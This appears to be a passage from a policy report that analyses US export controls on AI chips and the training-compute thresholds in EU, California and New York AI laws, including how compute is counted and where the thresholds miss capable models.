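The H100 is faster when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for everyone but has to do separate arithmetic for each user. By this calculation, the H20 stays ahead up to about 44 users. With 300 users, the H100 could generate nearly seven times as many tokens. In practice the H20 does somewhat better, because the chip also has to store and read each user's conversation. The model would leave only 10 gigabytes free for conversations on an H100, compared with 26 on an H20.

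The H20 is a poor chip for training, where arithmetic matters more. TPP was therefore a reasonable measure of the H20's usefulness for training, but a bad one for inference.

### Memory speed becomes a limit

American officials first restricted fast memory sold on its own. A December 2024 rule added high-bandwidth memory to the control list entry that covers AI chips, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The rule covers memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. But it didn't apply to memory packaged with a processor, so Chinese companies could still get fast memory by buying H20s.

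In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, interconnect or a combination of the two. This made interconnect a measure again, 18 months after the bureau had dropped it. Nvidia told investors that the change could cost it up to $5.5 billion. The government began licensing H20 sales that summer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that opened the way to H200 sales, sets limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth. Officials review a license application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X is closer, with a TPP of about 20,800 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, according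 to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

The rule's limit on memory speed covers memory inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer can't avoid it by moving memory elsewhere on the circuit board. The limit excludes memory that the chip reaches through its interconnect, as long as the seller reports that traffic as interconnect speed. The rule sets no maximum for interconnect speed, so a designer could in theory add fast memory that way. But officials would see the reported speed in the application and could refuse the license.

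Checking has become stricter too. The 2022 rule relied on the chip speed stated in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. Under the January rule, the seller must report TPP, memory speed, memory capacity, interconnect speed and peak power, and explain any changes since the chip's launch. The independent laboratory chooses which chips in each batch to test.

The January rule is also the best measure so far against chips designed to fit a limit. Only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared qualify, and shipments of each product to China are capped at half of its American shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* notes that this restricts models made only for China. Such a model has no American sales, so its cap is zero.

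These conditions matter because a designer could meet the two numerical limits by dividing a chip. A B200 consists of two dies in one package, with a combined TPP of about 40,000 and memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second. Sold separately, each half would have a TPP of about 20,000 and memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second, below both limits. Two halves joined by a fast link could do much of what a B200 does, but the requirement that the chip already be on sale in the United States would rule them out.

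### Shorter numbers

AI chips increasingly work with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but take less circuitry and memory. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. An H100, for example, does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion on 8-bit ones. If the rules counted only operations per second, a chip's score would depend on which format the seller quoted. TPP avoids this by multiplying operations per second by the numbers' length in bits, so the H100 gets the same score in both formats (990 × 16 = 1,980 × 8).

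Multiplying by bit length also corrects some of the exaggeration in advertisements. The reseller SuperX says that a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips does 70 times as many AI operations as a standard H100 server. This compares 4-bit operations on the rack with, presumably, 8-bit operations on the server, since the H100 has no 4-bit format. Adjusting for bit length cuts the ratio to 35. The rack has 72 chips and the server has eight, so each GB300 has a TPP of a little over 60,000, about four times that of an H100.

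TPP can still overstate a chip's speed on 8-bit work, as that figure shows. On 8-bit numbers, the same chip is only about two and a half times as fast as an H100, which would give it a TPP of about 40,000. Nvidia designed it to be especially fast with 4-bit numbers, and because the highest score counts, its legal TPP is 50% higher. The November 2026 rule's threshold for rented chips is a total TPP of 12 million, which takes about 200 of these chips or 760 H100s. For 8-bit work, though, those 200 chips would be equivalent to only about 500 H100s.

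A fixed TPP limit can also become weaker as developers learn to use shorter numbers. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 can do 150 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 4-bit ones. If a developer could train an equally good model with 4-bit numbers, the same limit would allow four times as much useful arithmetic. The real gain would be smaller because some training steps still need longer numbers. Developers already do some of their training with shorter numbers. DeepSeek, for example, used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's arithmetic on the H800s.

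### Gaming chips

Gaming chips do much the same arithmetic as AI chips, and they get faster every year. The Bureau of Industry and Security didn't want its new limits to cover more and more ordinary gaming chips over time, so its October 2023 rule exempts a chip if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. Gaming chips at or above that threshold don't get the exemption, though a seller may be able to ship them to China after giving notice.

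Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip, has a TPP of about 5,300. For China, Nvidia made a slower version, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The 4090 D's performance density is nearly 8, so it would need a license if Nvidia marketed it for data centers. Its legal status therefore depends on whom Nvidia meant to sell it to as well as on its measured performance. A data center with thousands of these chips would have less memory per chip and much slower links between chips than one with H100s, but its owner could still use it for smaller models.

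### Many chips below the limit

Most of these limits apply to one chip at a time, while developers use thousands together. A server with eight H20s has a total TPP of about 18,900, more than a single H100's. Epoch AI estimates Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 32,000 H100-equivalents, which would equal roughly 210,000 H20s. That many H20s, at 40 percent utilization, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months, even though each chip was below the limits of the 2023 rule.

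Faster links between chips make the limits on individual chips less meaningful. The server maker Gigabyte lists a total bandwidth of 130 terabytes per second among the 72 chips in a GB300 rack, or about 1,800 gigabytes per second for each chip. That is three times the 2022 limit, and it lets the rack work almost as one very large chip.

The bureau has also tried to set limits for whole machines. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a license for chips and other parts they know are going into a Chinese supercomputer. The bureau defines a supercomputer as a machine that can do at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a room 20 meters square and 3 meters high. An H20 does about 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 4,500 of them in a room that size would qualify. The same chips spread through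 a larger hall could train the same models but might not count as a supercomputer. The definition also ignores the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI mostly uses.

The November 2026 rule avoids both problems by adding up TPP across a data center and any sites linked to it, however much space they take up. But Morrison Foerster says the rule covers only types of chips already on the control list. A foreign data center full of chips just below the individual limits would therefore seem to fall outside the rule, even if its combined TPP were far above 12 million.

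## Measuring a model: training-compute thresholds in law

Export rules limit the chips a developer can buy. Several laws instead regulate the models developers train. These laws set a training-compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a model's developer has legal duties. Lawmakers wanted to single out the most capable models but had no agreed way to measure capability, especially before a model exists. They chose compute as a substitute because developers can count it.

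### The laws and their status

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. As Ansari notes, the order also covered cloud companies with clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. A cluster of that speed, about 100,000 H100s, could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month at 40 percent utilization. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

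California and New York have since written the same training-compute threshold into law. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025 (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Amendments signed in March 2026 made New York's RAISE Act similar to SB 53.

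| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked January 2025 | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Enforceable since August 2026 | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days |
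| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Takes effect January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |

The deadlines for incident reports come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state laws face a federal challenge because Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to contest state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

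The EU postponed other parts of its AI Act in 2026, but its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on August 2. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks after the rules became enforceable, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information. The requests included extra questions for developers whose models pose "systemic risk", the legal category that the 10²⁵ threshold is meant to identify (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

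The European Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to decide whether a model is general-purpose, a status that brings duties on documentation and copyright. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat this number as an indication that other facts can override. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, would probably qualify, and the guidelines usually hold the coordinator responsible when a model is trained by a collaboration, as this one was.

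### How a developer counts

The Commission's guidelines let a developer start from the hardware or from the model. One of their examples is a language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. Assuming 50 percent utilization, the hardware method gives:

370,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

Another example has 2.6 billion parameters and went through 61 billion tokens of data 164 times. Every repetition counts, so the developer enters 10 trillion tokens:

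6 × 2.6 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The guidelines count all operations equally, whereas TPP adjusts for the bit length of the numbers. A developer using the hardware method therefore has to know which number format the chips used, because the wrong peak speed could double or halve the estimate.

The estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent, in the developer's best judgment. That should be easy for a developer with access to the records, since the two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B differed by only about 15 percent.

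The margin matters only for models near the threshold. A developer could report 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.2 × 10²⁵, and so stay out of the systemic-risk category. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is at about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so whether it crosses the threshold could depend on a small amount of further training.

Developers also have to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. If they expect to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, they must keep counting the compute they use throughout development. Compute is easier to assess this early than capabilities, because the developer has already set aside the chips, while nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

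Checking the developer's figure is harder. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to verify reported compute or detect undisclosed runs. An inspector could estimate compute from the chip records and again from the model's size and training data, and the two estimates should roughly agree. This comparison would expose careless arithmetic, but it would miss a whole stage of training left out of both sets of records unless the inspector also knew how many chips the developer had and how the rest were being used.

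### What goes into the count

Most disagreements over how to count compute concern which compute to attribute to a model. The European Commission's general rule for the 10²⁵ threshold is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but it lists exceptions.

| Use of compute | Counts toward 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Initial training on a large body of data | Yes |
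| Later training by the same developer, including reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate | No |
| Training a separate model that grades this one's answers | No |
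| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Testing the model | No |

The guidelines don't explicitly mention failed training runs. A run that the developer abandons and restarts from scratch seems to fall under the exception for experiments, while a run whose parameters the developer keeps would count in full. The exception is large, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Counting experiments would be difficult, though, because one experiment can inform many later models.

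Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generates, can change the total much more than one might expect. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one. Suppose a developer has a 400-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best trillion, and trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them:

writing: 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

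training: 6 × 70 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 4 × 10²³ FLOP

Generating the synthetic data accounts for 95 percent of the compute counted. If the developer published the data, the same model's counted compute would be only a twentieth as large. This exception is practical and unrelated to the model's capability. The Commission makes it because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data.

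The example also involves distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The compute used to train the 400-billion-parameter model doesn't count toward the smaller model's total, even though the smaller model benefits from it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from frontier models, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The definition in the amended text, published by the New York State Senate, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but no longer mentions distillation.

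When a company fine-tunes another company's model, meaning it trains the finished model further, the Commission's guidelines generally treat it as the new model's provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore spend 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on changing the model, more than the threshold for a new one, and still not take on a provider's duties. The Commission acknowledges that few companies currently use enough compute to become providers under this rule.

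California's earlier bill SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would instead have set a fixed threshold, covering any fine-tuning of a covered model that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's act counts compute from both the original training and later changes, but a company becomes a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A small firm that modifies someone else's large model therefore seems to be exempt.

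### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Rules for counting training compute matter only if the total indicates what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-known case in which it didn't. Until then, OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each numbered GPT model as for the one before. But GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by Rahman (6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, up from 2.1 × 10²⁵). Epoch AI still found dramatic improvements from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the leading benchmarks of the time, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

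GPT-5 also seems to have taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, the model it replaced. A comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* implies 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5. That is a forum user's estimate, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which expects GPT-4.5 to have taken slightly less compute than Grok 4's roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If these estimates are right, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

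Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, the training that follows pretraining, a model's initial training on a very large body of data. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to train models to reason through problems using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance.

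In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. In the same proportions, a model that would have taken 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above the American threshold, would take 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the European one. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

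OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

The EU and both states count compute used for reinforcement learning, so it is not a loophole in these laws. Reinforcement learning did weaken the link between compute and capability, because a small amount had a very large effect. The weakening may be temporary. Epoch cites one estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 percent of pretraining compute would equal it in eight months, and any further growth would noticeably raise the total. Epoch therefore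 expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

### How many models pass each number

The table combines published estimates with calculations from the models' size and training data.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 535B-A23B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| LongCat 2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Borderline | No |
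| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 3–6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

GPT-5 was typical in falling between the two thresholds. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models were trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European threshold would have covered most of the leading models of that period, while the American one would have covered few.

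Analysts disagree about whether any model had passed 10²⁶. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says none had and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above the training runs at the time. The second claim can't be right if Epoch's estimates are even roughly correct, since they put GPT-5 within a factor of two of the threshold.

In Europe the concern is that too many models will cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. The site also cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives a secondhand count of more than 30 such models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)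 put the number of models above 10²⁴ FLOP at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025.

### The same capability for less compute

A threshold stays the same while developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. At the often-cited rate of a threefold reduction each year, the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-4 would have fallen below 10²⁵ FLOP about eight months after GPT-4's release and below 10²⁴ in less than three years.

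DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check. DeepSeek released it 21 months after GPT-4 and trained it with about a sixth of the compute. If the two were equally capable, the compute needed to reach that capability fell about 2.9-fold a year. The true rate was probably higher, because V3 appears to be the more capable model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* still counts it as near the state of the art in August 2025. The tenfold saving from reasoning techniques came within months, on top of this gradual improvement, so an average annual rate can hide sudden drops.

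Training efficiency has also improved much more slowly for small models than for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its experiments on small models, together with other published results, account for less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute.

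Because of this, a rate measured at the frontier is a poor guide to how fast a low threshold goes out of date. Regulators worried about what people can train on a few chips can be somewhat reassured. Those worried about models just under 10²⁵ FLOP have less reason to be, because such models are large enough to benefit from most of the gains.

### Reasoning when the model is in use

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute after training. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and a user can have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Consider a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token:

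| Way of answering | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 500 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Long reasoning | 50,000 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 200 attempts with long reasoning | 10 million | 1 × 10¹⁸ |

The last method uses 20,000 times as much compute as the first, but the model's training total stays the same. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that the European and American thresholds all leave out inference. The paper suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses enough extra compute for each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the amount of inference compute needed to replace training compute surely varies by task. The substitution works best where someone can easily check which attempt succeeded.

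Unlike training compute, this compute is needed again for every answer. The most compute-intensive method uses 10¹⁸ FLOP per answer, so ten million answers would take 10²⁵ FLOP, and only someone with many chips could offer it widely. A government that controls access to chips can still limit such use, even though its training threshold doesn't. But a person seeking help with one dangerous project may need only a few answers, and a single H100 could produce each one in about 40 minutes at the speed Meta reached in training.

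Some of this computing is counted later. If a developer uses the best answers as private training data for its next model, the European guidelines count the compute used to generate those answers and all the failed attempts.

### A first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training-compute thresholds as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, then rely on other evidence to decide what the developer must do. A threshold exempts developers below it, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden is small because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

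Sara Hooker argued the same year that thresholds are shortsighted. As Ansari summarizes her argument, thresholds don't account for improvements made when a model is in use, and they rely on a stable relationship between compute and capability that doesn't exist.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 have since provided evidence for Hooker's view of that relationship. A model's compute is a poor guide to its rank among the leading models, and developers can change the relationship within a year. But a first filter doesn't have to rank models, only to select those that need a closer look. The 10²⁵ threshold would have caught GPT-4, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and a developer whose model turned out to be harmless could have contested the classification. Missing a model such as DeepSeek-V3 is a worse error than catching a harmless one, because then nobody is required to examine the model more closely.

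California's law partly avoids this problem by regulating developers as well as models. It applies to companies that have "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. OpenAI would probably be covered because of GPT-4.5, even if GPT-5 fell below the threshold. The problem remains for companies that have never trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and for duties that apply only to models above that threshold.

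Changing the European threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Raising it to 10²⁶ would exclude GPT-5 and most of the leading models of 2023 to 2025, while lowering it to 3 × 10²⁴ would include DeepSeek-V3 along with many less capable models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and it made a review one of its priorities for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to an update.

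The Commission can also designate an individual model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute. It would use this power to cover another model like DeepSeek-V3, but it would first have to identify and evaluate the model without the advance notice that a threshold provides.
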